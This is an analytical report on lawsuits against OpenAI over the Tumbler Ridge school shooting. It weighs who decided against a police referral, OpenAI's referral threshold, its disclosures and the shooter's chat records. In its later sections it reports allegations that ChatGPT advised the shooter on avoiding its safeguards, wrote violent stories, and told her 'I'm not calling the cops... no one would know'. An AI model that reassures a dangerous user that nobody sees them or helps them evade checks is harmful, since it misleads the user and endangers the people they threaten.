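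"Not involved" could mean that Altman had never heard of the shooter before February 2026, or that he received a summary in June 2025 and left the matter to others. The plaintiffs say he "ratified" the decision, which normally means approving something another person has already done. If he read a message about the case and raised no objection, OpenAI's lawyers might say he was not involved, while the plaintiffs' lawyers might say he ratified the decision.

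According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, British Columbia goes further than alleging ratification. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and it cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. But the Journal's February article names no leader, so Altman's name must have come from another source or from the assumption that "leaders" included him. Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Even if that is true, it does not show who decided against making the call.

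Altman's apology in April does not show that he was involved either. Chief executives regularly apologise for what others in their companies did, and he would have had good reason to apologise for this even if he first learned of it from the news.

The court will probably not settle the point soon. A motion to dismiss does not test whether the allegations are true, so OpenAI's denial states its position but does not prove it. The hearing is due on 11 February 2027. If the cases continue, the plaintiffs can question the people involved under oath.

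Some records might also come out through the privacy commissioner of British Columbia, who is investigating OpenAI and has ordered it to produce documents related to the shooting. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. Companies fight such orders for many reasons, including doubts about whether a foreign regulator has authority over them, so the challenge is weak evidence that the documents are damaging.

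Who made the decision should be much easier to establish than why. If the Journal is right, about a dozen people discussed the account, and some of them took their concerns to someone more senior. They know whom they asked and what answer they got. Until they testify or OpenAI releases its records, the public accounts rest on the following:

| Who | Account of the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
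| The Wall Street Journal, February 2026 | About a dozen staff debated; some urged a police report; unnamed leaders declined | Anonymous sources; OpenAI confirms that it considered a report |
| Gebala's lawyers, April 2026 | Twelve employees "demanded" a referral; Altman named, but the leaders' identities "not yet known" in substance | Unsworn complaint; Reuters found that an April complaint cites the Journal for the staff's finding |
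| Tim Marple | Referrals force OpenAI to share information about its product | Worked on the investigations team in 2024, before this decision |
| September complaints | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators; Altman ratified the decision | On information and belief, from an alleged general practice |
| Jason Kwon, September 2026 | Lehane was not involved; the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon | Unsworn statement to Bond by the executive who oversees those teams |
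| British Columbia, September 2026 | Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team | The Journal's sources, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Stacey's amended complaint, December 2026 | OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice | Allegation reported by EconoTimes, which names no decision-maker |
| OpenAI's motion, December 2026 | Altman was not involved; valuation, image and an IPO were not the reason | Denial by the company's lawyers, reported by EconoTimes |

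## OpenAI's stated reasons for not calling police

OpenAI has consistently said since February 2026 that the first account fell short of its referral threshold because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. It has also cited users' privacy and the distress an unexpected police visit can cause as general reasons for caution about referrals. It has not said that the account met the threshold but that it decided against a referral because of privacy.

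### From an automated flag to a police report

The most detailed description of the review procedure is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post that the company published on 28 April, the day before the families filed the April complaints. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Automated systems look for signs of violence or other rule-breaking in what users write and do. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and others are AI models that reason about a conversation.
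2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI revokes the user's access. This can include disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones.
4. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more in-depth investigation, which assesses the risk using "structured criteria". If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

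Closing an account and calling the police are separate decisions, and OpenAI says it does not report most of its bans for violence to the police.

That was the procedure in April 2026, and it may have been different in June 2025. The main source for the earlier period is the February letter to the Canadian government, in which O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and that it then went to human review. After that review, OpenAI concluded that the user had broken its usage policy but that the account did not warrant a referral.

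O'Leary did not mention an in-depth investigation or structured criteria, so it is unclear whether the first account reached anything like the fourth step. If the plaintiffs are right that the Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral, the account probably did reach it. A written risk assessment from that stage would be among the most useful documents in the case, because it would record what the investigators thought before anyone knew about the shooting.

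### The referral threshold in June 2025

OpenAI has worded its test in several ways:

| Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI's public post |
| February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI, as quoted by Edelson PC |
| 26 February 2026 | "credible and imminent planning" | O'Leary's letter |
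| 28 April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI's public post |

The earliest wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the company published about two months after it closed the first account. OpenAI wrote that a small team reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others, and that it "may refer" a case to the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat. The word "may" left the company free to decline to refer a case even when its reviewers found such a threat. By April 2026 OpenAI was using the firmer wording "we notify law enforcement".

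The difference between "planning" and "risk" could matter more, because someone can be a serious risk to others without describing a plan to a chatbot. If the reviewers in June 2025 were looking for a plan, they would probably have wanted to see a target, a weapon and a date, and violent scenarios alone might not have been enough. But O'Leary used both words in the same letter, so the difference may only be loose drafting. The written criteria that reviewers used that month would show whether they were looking for a plan.

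Every version of OpenAI's explanation includes the word "imminent". The shooter attacked eight months after OpenAI closed her account, so the company was literally right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. This defends the decision better than it defends the rule, because a test that requires imminence will miss people who are dangerous but not yet ready to attack, and eight months' warning could have helped police. The plaintiffs can also reply that reviewers have to judge by the evidence they have at the time, and that an attack can look imminent and then not happen for a while.

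The plaintiffs' April complaints said the reviewers thought an attack was imminent. But in November, McIntyre described the plaintiffs' claim as being that two employees who reviewed the account saw "a credible threat of serious physical harm", which covers everything in OpenAI's test except imminence. If that accurately describes what the two employees thought, they and the company may have agreed that the user was frightening and disagreed only about how soon she might act, or about whether that should matter.

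### How the criteria changed

O'Leary wrote her letter under pressure. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Solomon had called OpenAI's decision "very disturbing" and summoned its senior safety staff to Ottawa. According to DW, Canadian officials had also warned of regulation if the company didn't change its practices. The letter came two days after the Ottawa meeting.

In it, O'Leary described changes OpenAI had already made to its referral criteria. The company had worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts to refine how it defined an imminent and credible risk. Mental-health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. OpenAI had also made the criteria "more flexible", because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack.

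She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police under the new criteria "if it were discovered today". But anyone applying them to that account today would know that its owner killed eight people. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those from other flagged accounts and give them to reviewers who didn't recognise them.

The new criteria still require a threat to be imminent. Reviewers could refer an account eight months before its owner's attack only if they inferred imminence from much less evidence than before. The change in practice may therefore be larger than the change in wording.

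At least part of OpenAI's change to looser criteria appears to predate the shooting. In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in the experts "several months ago". She gave no date for the greater flexibility about target, means and timing, which is the change that matters most for this account.

Her promises were clearly a response to the shooting. OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, get better at detecting people who return after it closes their accounts, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. It would also keep working with the Canadian government on the referral criteria.

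In March, Solomon also asked Altman to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He was in effect asking whether other accounts like the shooter's fell short of the old threshold but would meet the new one.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October, mainly to ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will be more cautious with information that could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to users it believes are under 18 even without such signs.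 The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

In the same post, OpenAI gave a first count of its recent referrals and announced a Community Safety Report. Rijo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that these reports will begin in early 2027. In September, the Government of British Columbia said that earlier commitments by Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

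### Privacy, police visits and the charge of pretext

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI tries to spot signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the "vast majority" of people, who use its products responsibly. Kwon told Bond much the same about the teams that handle referrals. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

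These are reasonable concerns, especially since people tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell anyone they know. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in privacy, because customers who thought ChatGPT might inform on them would probably use it less. That interest is selfish, but it is different from the motive in the concealment claim, which is to hide how many users are dangerous.

The plaintiffs argue that privacy was a pretext. They point out that police had already been to the shooter's home and temporarily removed guns from it, so another visit would have been nothing new for the household. The RCMP could also have read a warning from OpenAI alongside their own records, and a teenager's violent conversations about guns would have looked more serious to officers who had once taken guns from her home.

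This is a good argument that a referral would have been useful and done little harm. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI's worry about a distressing police visit was a pretext, because its staff presumably didn't know about the earlier visits or the guns. The plaintiffs would need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew.

The police history exposes a weakness in OpenAI's procedure. Its reviewers see what a user types and how the account is used, but usually not whether there are guns in the house or whether anyone has called the police about the user before. The police are much better placed to judge whether a threat is credible. It is odd to require strong evidence of credibility before telling them anything, since telling them is often the only way to get that evidence. O'Leary partly acknowledged the problem when she wrote that OpenAI had decided "based on what we could see at that time".

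The same history makes it harder to know what a call would have achieved. British Columbia says a call could have prevented the attack. But the police had already intervened in this household and had removed the guns only temporarily. A warning might have led them to do more, or to make another visit that changed nothing.

The plaintiffs could find better support for the charge of pretext in OpenAI's August 2025 post. OpenAI wrote that it might refer threats against other people to the police, and did not mention privacy. In the next sentence, it wrote that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for people's privacy. So within about two months of the decision, its public position was that a serious enough danger to others outweighed the user's privacy. Privacy can explain why OpenAI set a high threshold, but it is a poor reason for not reporting someone who met that threshold.

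Privacy law was probably not much of an obstacle either. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, and O'Leary did not claim that any law had prevented a referral. Mark Stacey has compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist and, McIntyre reports, cited a California case that requires therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may be a complete answer in law, but California expects therapists to act when a patient threatens someone's life, even though they promise patients far more confidentiality than OpenAI promises its users.

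OpenAI's concern for privacy may have been sincere, but it can't justify the decision by itself. The company's defence depends on whether its staff honestly thought the account fell short of the threshold.

### Honest mistake or concealment?

The August 2025 post is better evidence for an honest mistake than for concealment. OpenAI published its imminence test more than five months before the shooting, so it did not invent the test afterwards as an excuse. It also told the public, without any obvious need to, that some people planning to harm others were using ChatGPT and that it had a team to review their conversations, which a company determined to hide this would have been unlikely to do. But OpenAI gave no numbers, and the plaintiffs say it wanted to hide them.

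The date when OpenAI loosened its criteria could help the company even more. The plaintiffs' theory is that its leaders were trying to avoid a wave of referrals. If they made referrals easier in late 2025, when nobody outside the company knew about the shooter's account, they were making that wave more likely. Dated drafts of the criteria should quickly show when the change was made. If the important change came after 10 February, it would be very weak evidence of the motive in June, because by then any company in OpenAI's position would have loosened its rules.

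An early change would also raise the question of why OpenAI didn't review the accounts it had closed under the old criteria. OpenAI has said that the shooter's account would have qualified for a referral under the new criteria. If the company changed them in, say, November and then reviewed the previous six months, it could have warned the RCMP well before the attack. O'Leary's phrase "if it were discovered today" suggests that the new criteria applied only to new cases. Most organisations that change a rule don't reopen their old files, so the lack of a review could easily have been an oversight. It would also be consistent with OpenAI not wanting to know how many people it had failed to report.

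OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account now is the most useful one to the plaintiffs. The company still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", so those words could apparently always have covered an account like this one, and someone in 2025 chose to read them more narrowly. A wish to limit referrals would explain that choice, but so would inexperience. OpenAI now accepts that a user can pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing, and its staff plausibly hadn't fully appreciated this in June.

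Other facts fit both explanations about equally well. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody, as it would have done whether it was honestly applying a strict rule or had something to hide. Its refusal to refer suicidal users to police could reflect a commitment to privacy, or a dislike of any police report that drew attention to ChatGPT's effects on people. Its explanation didn't change between February and December, when EconoTimes reported the same phrase about "credible and imminent planning", but a company facing dozens of lawsuits would be careful to keep its explanation consistent whether or not it was true.

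OpenAI's documents fit a sincere but mistaken judgement somewhat better than they fit concealment. But one would expect them to favour the company, because it wrote all of them for outsiders, and all but the August 2025 post after the shooting.

### What Altman apologised for

Altman's letter to the town was dated 23 April, according to Newton's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reproduces it in full. Altman wrote that he had agreed with Eby and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, that a public apology was necessary but that the community first needed time to grieve.

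He said he was deeply sorry that OpenAI "did not alert law enforcement to the account that was banned in June". The company had already confirmed in February that it had banned the account and had not told the police.

Altman did not write that OpenAI should have called the police, though most people would take an apology for not calling to mean that, and he may well have meant it. He also did not say that the account met the referral threshold or that employees had wanted to call the police. He did not explain the decision, say who made it, or say whether he knew about it at the time. He acknowledged "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered" without saying that OpenAI had caused any of it.

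Some press coverage overstated what Altman admitted in his letter. Newton wrote that Altman admitted his company had not alerted the authorities "even after staff flagged the account internally", but the letter does not mention staff. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the letter was genuine and declined to add anything to it.

The apology could have slightly different legal effects in the two places where the parties want to hold the trial. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 prevents courts there from treating an apology as an admission of fault. US federal courts have no such general rule, so the plaintiffs may be able to use the letter in San Francisco.

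## How much violent use there is and what OpenAI has disclosed

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of hiding how many ChatGPT users its reviewers considered dangerous to others in June 2025, and no public figure for that number appears to exist. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published a worldwide count of the accounts it has flagged or closed for violence. The one relevant number it has released, over 200 referrals, covers July to September 2026, more than a year after the period at issue.

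The plaintiffs cannot show that the undisclosed total was large, and OpenAI would find it hard to show that it was small without publishing it. Edelson PC says it has asked OpenAI how many similar situations "they've known about and decided to bury". The firm's question assumes that OpenAI buried some, but OpenAI could still answer it well by publishing a count.

### What OpenAI counts in public

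OpenAI publishes a fair number of statistics about misuse and the police, but most of them don't measure violent use or OpenAI's referrals to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists how often governments asked it for user data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for information other than the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. The figures for the second half of 2025 were 224, 75 and 10, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures count requests from the authorities, not referrals by OpenAI, so they don't show how often it warned anyone.

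OpenAI's threat reports don't show how much violent use there is either. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, presents case studies of organised misuse, such as a Chinese influence operation, which is a different kind of problem from a teenager typing about guns at home. OpenAI also files a report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The latest one covers all of 2025, but a European report could not supply a worldwide total.

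A count of closed accounts would be little help in measuring violent use unless OpenAI also gave the reasons for the closures. For example, Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total can include people who broke its rules on which countries may use Claude.

OpenAI could probably produce the more useful count. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, so its systems must record the reason for at least those closures. But Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's October post did not give the number of accounts banned or paused.

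OpenAI publishes how many reports it makes of apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online companies to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It says it made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That is a very large number of reports about its own users, in a category at least as disturbing as violence, yet OpenAI disclosed it in a year when people expected the company to go public.

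This counts somewhat against the idea that any large total would be ruinous. But the plaintiffs can reasonably reply that the law requires these reports, so no executive has to decide whether to start making them. The public also probably sees someone who uploads abuse material as a criminal misusing a tool, while the plaintiffs say ChatGPT helps turn its users violent. So a high count of dangerous users, unlike a high count of abuse reports, might look like a fault in the product.

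### Two referrals a day

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is slightly more than two a day, from a service that O'Leary described as having hundreds of millions of users. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. The post therefore doesn't show how much referrals rose after the shooting. They very probably did rise, since OpenAI had loosened its criteria and dozens of plaintiffs were suing it for not making a referral.

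The figure is still the best available guide to what might have followed a report to the RCMP. At that rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. It would have to review many more conversations than it referred to the police, so the plaintiffs' allegation that referrals would have needed a dedicated team is plausible. But 800 is a small fraction of OpenAI's child-safety reports, and OpenAI volunteered the quarterly figure as a sign that its safeguards were working. Disclosing such a figure would have been more awkward in June 2025, before the public expected the company to make any referrals.

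The number of referrals also depends on how much the reviewers manage to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A short-staffed team will miss some dangerous users. If the team was short-staffed in 2025, OpenAI's leaders may not have known the number the plaintiffs say they were hiding, though they could have suspected it was high.

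One news story from August 2026 counts against the concealment claim. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), summarising a USA Today story, described it as still uncommon for OpenAI to report users to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI was then halfway through a quarter in which it made more than 200 such reports. Apparently it could make a couple of referrals a day without the press noticing how many there were, and people learned the total only because OpenAI announced it. The plaintiffs' theory depends on OpenAI's leaders having feared that referrals would expose the scale of the problem. They may have feared this, but so far it looks as if they would have been wrong.

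The story was about a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's October post linked to a similar case in Brazil, which Rijo describes. A farmer there is accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer says he is not guilty.

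In both cases the police seem to have received only what the user typed. An officer in Florida said the material did not include ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer has complained that they were missing there too. Tim Marple has said that referrals force OpenAI to share information about its product, but they reveal much less about how ChatGPT behaves if the company can leave out the replies, at least until the police come back with a warrant. A suspicious reader could argue that OpenAI leaves the replies out for that reason.

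Government officials may get better figures before the plaintiffs do. In February, O'Leary promised Canada "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but her letter contained no numbers. When Solomon asked in March for a new review of a year of flagged messages, Altman told him that reassessments were already under way, according to Osman. The results would be especially useful because that year includes June 2025. They could show how many other unreported users would qualify for a referral under OpenAI's newer criteria. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed the company over the safety of ChatGPT's users.

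OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report will probably not supply the missing figures. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and the company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular count. Unless the report adds older figures, its coverage will start a year after the decision that the lawsuits are about.

### Why is there a rate for suicide but not for violence?

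In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar estimate for people planning to hurt others.

The suicide figure is some of the better evidence against the concealment claim. OpenAI released it four months after the decision about the shooter, before anyone outside the company knew of that decision, and the number was far more alarming than anything it had to release. A company afraid of the public learning what people tell ChatGPT would be unlikely to do that.

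But OpenAI had reasons to publish this number that would not apply to violence. Edelson PC had sued it in August 2025 over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, so suicide was already a public problem for the company. OpenAI released the estimate along with claims that its newer model responded better to people in distress, which let it present ChatGPT as part of the solution.

A more important difference is that a rate for violent planning would have led people to ask how many of those users OpenAI had reported to the police. Nobody would have expected a matching number of police reports for the suicide rate, because OpenAI had already announced in August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the company had reported close to none of the users planning violence, its leaders might well have preferred not to publish the rate. This is the best version of the plaintiffs'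 argument here, and it fits the dates, but it is an inference about OpenAI's possible motives that no document supports.

OpenAI may also never have calculated a rate for violence. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Companies tend not to measure a problem until someone presses them to. By June 2025 OpenAI's systems were flagging violent conversations, so it had some raw counts, but turning those into a rate requires separating people with real plans from novelists, gamers and people venting anger. OpenAI did produce an estimate for suicide, which presents some of the same difficulties.

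In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its default model had become better at responding safely, with a gain of 52% in conversations about harming other people and 39% in those about suicide or self-harm. These tests measure how ChatGPT answers, not how often such conversations happen. But if OpenAI can build tests for both kinds of conversation, it could presumably estimate how common both are. By late 2026, after a massacre and dozens of lawsuits, inexperience is a weaker excuse for not publishing the rate of conversations about harming others than it was in 2025.

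### Three attacks before June 2025

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders knew by June 2025 of three attackers who had used ChatGPT. The evidence for this varies by attack.

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the fireworks and fuel inside it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Six days later the Las Vegas police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI told reporters that the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings.

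On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. OpenAI says it found an account linked to the suspect that month, so its staff could have read his conversations before they debated the Tumbler Ridge account in June. If OpenAI's systems had flagged the Florida account before the attack and nobody had called the police, the staff deciding in June would have known of a recent shooting that followed an unreported flag.

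On 20 May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Reports have linked his preparations to ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not seem to have said when it learned of this. The Finnish police were investigating a minor and may not have contacted an American company in the few weeks before the June decision. The plaintiffs' phrase "full knowledge" is accurate for Las Vegas, probably accurate for Florida and unproven for Finland.

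Police announced in January that the Las Vegas attacker had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI suffered no obvious damage from the disclosure. By June, the public already knew that people sometimes use ChatGPT to prepare violence, so OpenAI could have been hiding only how many people do.

### How many reports would be false alarms?

Future attackers are extremely rare, even among people who write frightening things, so it is very hard to know which people to report. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of OpenAI's figures.

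Suppose the company flags 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who will later attack someone. Suppose also that its reviewers pick out 90% of the future attackers and wrongly pick out only 1% of everyone else.

| | Future attackers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Referred to police | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not referred | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

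Fewer than one in a hundred of the people referred would be a future attacker. The reviewers wrongly refer only a small share of harmless users, but they review so many that wrong referrals far outnumber correct ones. For even half the referrals to be correct, they could wrongly refer only about one harmless user in 11,000, and no reviewer reading chat messages is likely to be that accurate.

This supports OpenAI's stated worry about needless police visits. The company could respond by requiring much stronger evidence. Suppose a stricter test catches only 30 of the 100 attackers but wrongly selects one harmless user in 10,000. OpenAI would then refer about 130 users, nearly a quarter of whom would be attackers, but it would leave 70 attackers unreported instead of 10.

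Moving from the strict test to the loose one would mean about 165 extra false alarms for each extra attacker referred, and it isn't obvious whether that would be worthwhile. Many people would accept that ratio if the attacks were school shootings and a police visit had a decent chance of preventing one. The false alarms are a reason for a company to want a high threshold, but they don't show that OpenAI's was the right one.

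Some of the "false" referrals would still be useful. The Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend may never have attacked her, which would make him a false alarm in the table, but he was committing serious crimes and the police had good reason to stop him. So the share of referrals worth making is higher than the share that concern future killers.

The same example helps the plaintiffs. A company that consistently applied the looser test would report more than 10,000 users to the police, and headlines would focus on that number. Few readers would realize that nearly all of those users were never going to attack anyone. Executives could dread that total even if they knew it greatly overstated the danger, and knowing this might make them dread it more.

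Even the true figure for 2025 would therefore not show which worry OpenAI's leaders had. It would help more to know how people at OpenAI used whatever estimate they had. Staff worried about false alarms would probably have tried to measure how often their reviewers were wrong, while those worried about headlines would more likely have asked the communications department how the total would look.

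## What the shooter's chat records show, and the dispute over releasing them

Only messages the shooter wrote on her first account, before OpenAI closed it, can show what the company knew in June 2025. She wrote the messages on her second account later, and OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the attack.

Some coverage of the amended complaints blurs this distinction. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) describes filings that accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the authorities to the shooter's plans despite internal warnings. But those warnings date from June 2025, and at least some of the messages about shootings came later. *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) likewise does not separate her earlier use of ChatGPT from her later use. None of the messages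 that reporters have quoted from before the closure mentions a plan for the Tumbler Ridge attack, and OpenAI says she never named the school to ChatGPT, but a reader of this coverage could easily conclude that OpenAI's staff read such a plan and kept quiet.

### Which account the messages came from

Johnson and EconoTimes give dates for three of the exchanges in the amended complaints. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) dates the violent stories only to the months before the attack. The last column of this table is inferred from those dates.

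| What the plaintiffs allege | Date | Likely account |
|---|---|---|
| She told ChatGPT that she thought about a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought | Spring 2025 | First |
| She asked whether people would idolise her after a mass shooting | About August 2025 | Second |
| ChatGPT sent its final message, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing" | 10 February 2026 | Second |
| ChatGPT wrote stories in which she killed people | "Months before" the attack | Unclear, perhaps both |
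| She said she had access to guns and discussed real violence | Unclear | Unclear |
| She said she would attack West Edmonton Mall, a large shopping centre in Alberta | Unclear | Unclear |

Both sides presumably know the missing dates, since chat records normally include the time of each message.

### What reviewers could have read in June 2025

The spring 2025 exchange is the best public evidence of what was on the first account. According to the complaint that Johnson quotes, the shooter wrote that she thought about doing harm, including a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the police, and that she found it satisfying to imagine herself as the perpetrator. ChatGPT allegedly answered that dark thoughts with no intention of acting on them were more common than people realised. She objected, writing, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't."

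This exchange sounds worse than the "scenarios involving gun violence" that the Wall Street Journal first reported, because those could have been fiction. Here she was writing about her own wishes, and she rejected the harmless interpretation ChatGPT offered. A reviewer who read this would have had good reason to think she might hurt someone.

The exchange is much weaker evidence that an attack was imminent. She wrote that she had not acted, and the quoted lines contain no target or date. On its own, the exchange might not have met the referral threshold.

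It is also unclear whether the reviewers read it. OpenAI's systems flagged the account in June, and "spring" could mean March or the week before the flag. The reviewers probably read it if they followed the procedure OpenAI described in 2026, and OpenAI's records should show which conversations they opened. The leaders who turned down a referral may have seen less than the reviewers, perhaps only a summary, so what the investigators passed on to them matters more to the concealment claim than the full contents of the account.

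The plaintiffs allege that the shooter asked ChatGPT whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall and later wrote that she was going to do it. The date of this exchange could matter a great deal. If she wrote this on her first account and the reviewers saw it, they had a named target and a stated intention, and OpenAI would struggle to explain how it found no "credible and imminent planning". There would then be more reason to suspect a hidden motive. The exchange has no bearing on the June decision if it took place on the second account.

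There are two reasons to suspect that the threat against a named target came later. If it had been made on the first account, it would be among the strongest facts in the plaintiffs' case, so they would probably have stressed its date and reporters would probably have repeated it. O'Leary's letter also said that the first account would qualify for a referral under criteria that no longer require a target, means and timing together, which suggests that the account lacked at least one of these. Neither reason is conclusive, and O'Leary was defending her company.

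Judge Corley wrote in her order of 3 December that the cases concern ChatGPT's responses to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the shooter said this on the first account, reviewers had reason to think she was a troubled teenager. That would make OpenAI's stated worry that a police visit could distress a young person more believable, but it would also have given the company more reason to get her help.

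### The second account and hindsight

EconoTimes reports that the plaintiffs allege the shooter used another account after OpenAI closed her first, and that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid its safeguards. They also allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories at her repeated request. In one she murders a child, and in another she attacks an unnamed mall and kills police officers who respond. The stories are relevant to the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, but any written after June 2025 cannot show that OpenAI should have called the police that month.

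The message in the conversation titled "School Shooting Timing" dates from the day of the attack, so OpenAI could not have known about it when it stayed silent in June. The title may not be the shooter's own wording, because ChatGPT usually generates titles automatically. The conversation is still relevant to a separate complaint, that OpenAI should have detected a returning user.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT told the shooter in a reply about West Edmonton Mall, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." When the shooter pointed out that a bot could not call the police anyway, ChatGPT allegedly agreed and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know."

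ChatGPT's reply is evidence of how badly it could answer a dangerous user, but not of why OpenAI did not make a referral. The reply reads like a statement of the policy the plaintiffs accuse the company of having, but ChatGPT generates text in response to a conversation and had no information about what OpenAI's executives had decided or would decide. The assurance was also misleading, because OpenAI's staff do read some flagged conversations. If she received it after June 2025, they had already read some of hers.

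The two sides also disagree about updates that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025, when the shooter was using her second account. The plaintiffs say the updates made it easier for her to get violent content, while OpenAI says they made it harder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that she received a series of "safe-completion" responses, which try to give whatever help is safe instead of simply refusing. OpenAI says she then wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

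If that is right, the updates worked at least in part. But heavy use can fall by 90% and still be substantial, and the plaintiffs say she was still receiving messages from ChatGPT on the day of the shooting. If she moved to another company's chatbot, that company may have records of some of her later conversations.

### Reading OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI said in its motion of 6 December that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and sent more than 500 messages urging her to seek professional help. It also said that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or to any plaintiff. The press reports do not say whether these figures cover her first account, her second or both, but totals this large probably combine the two.

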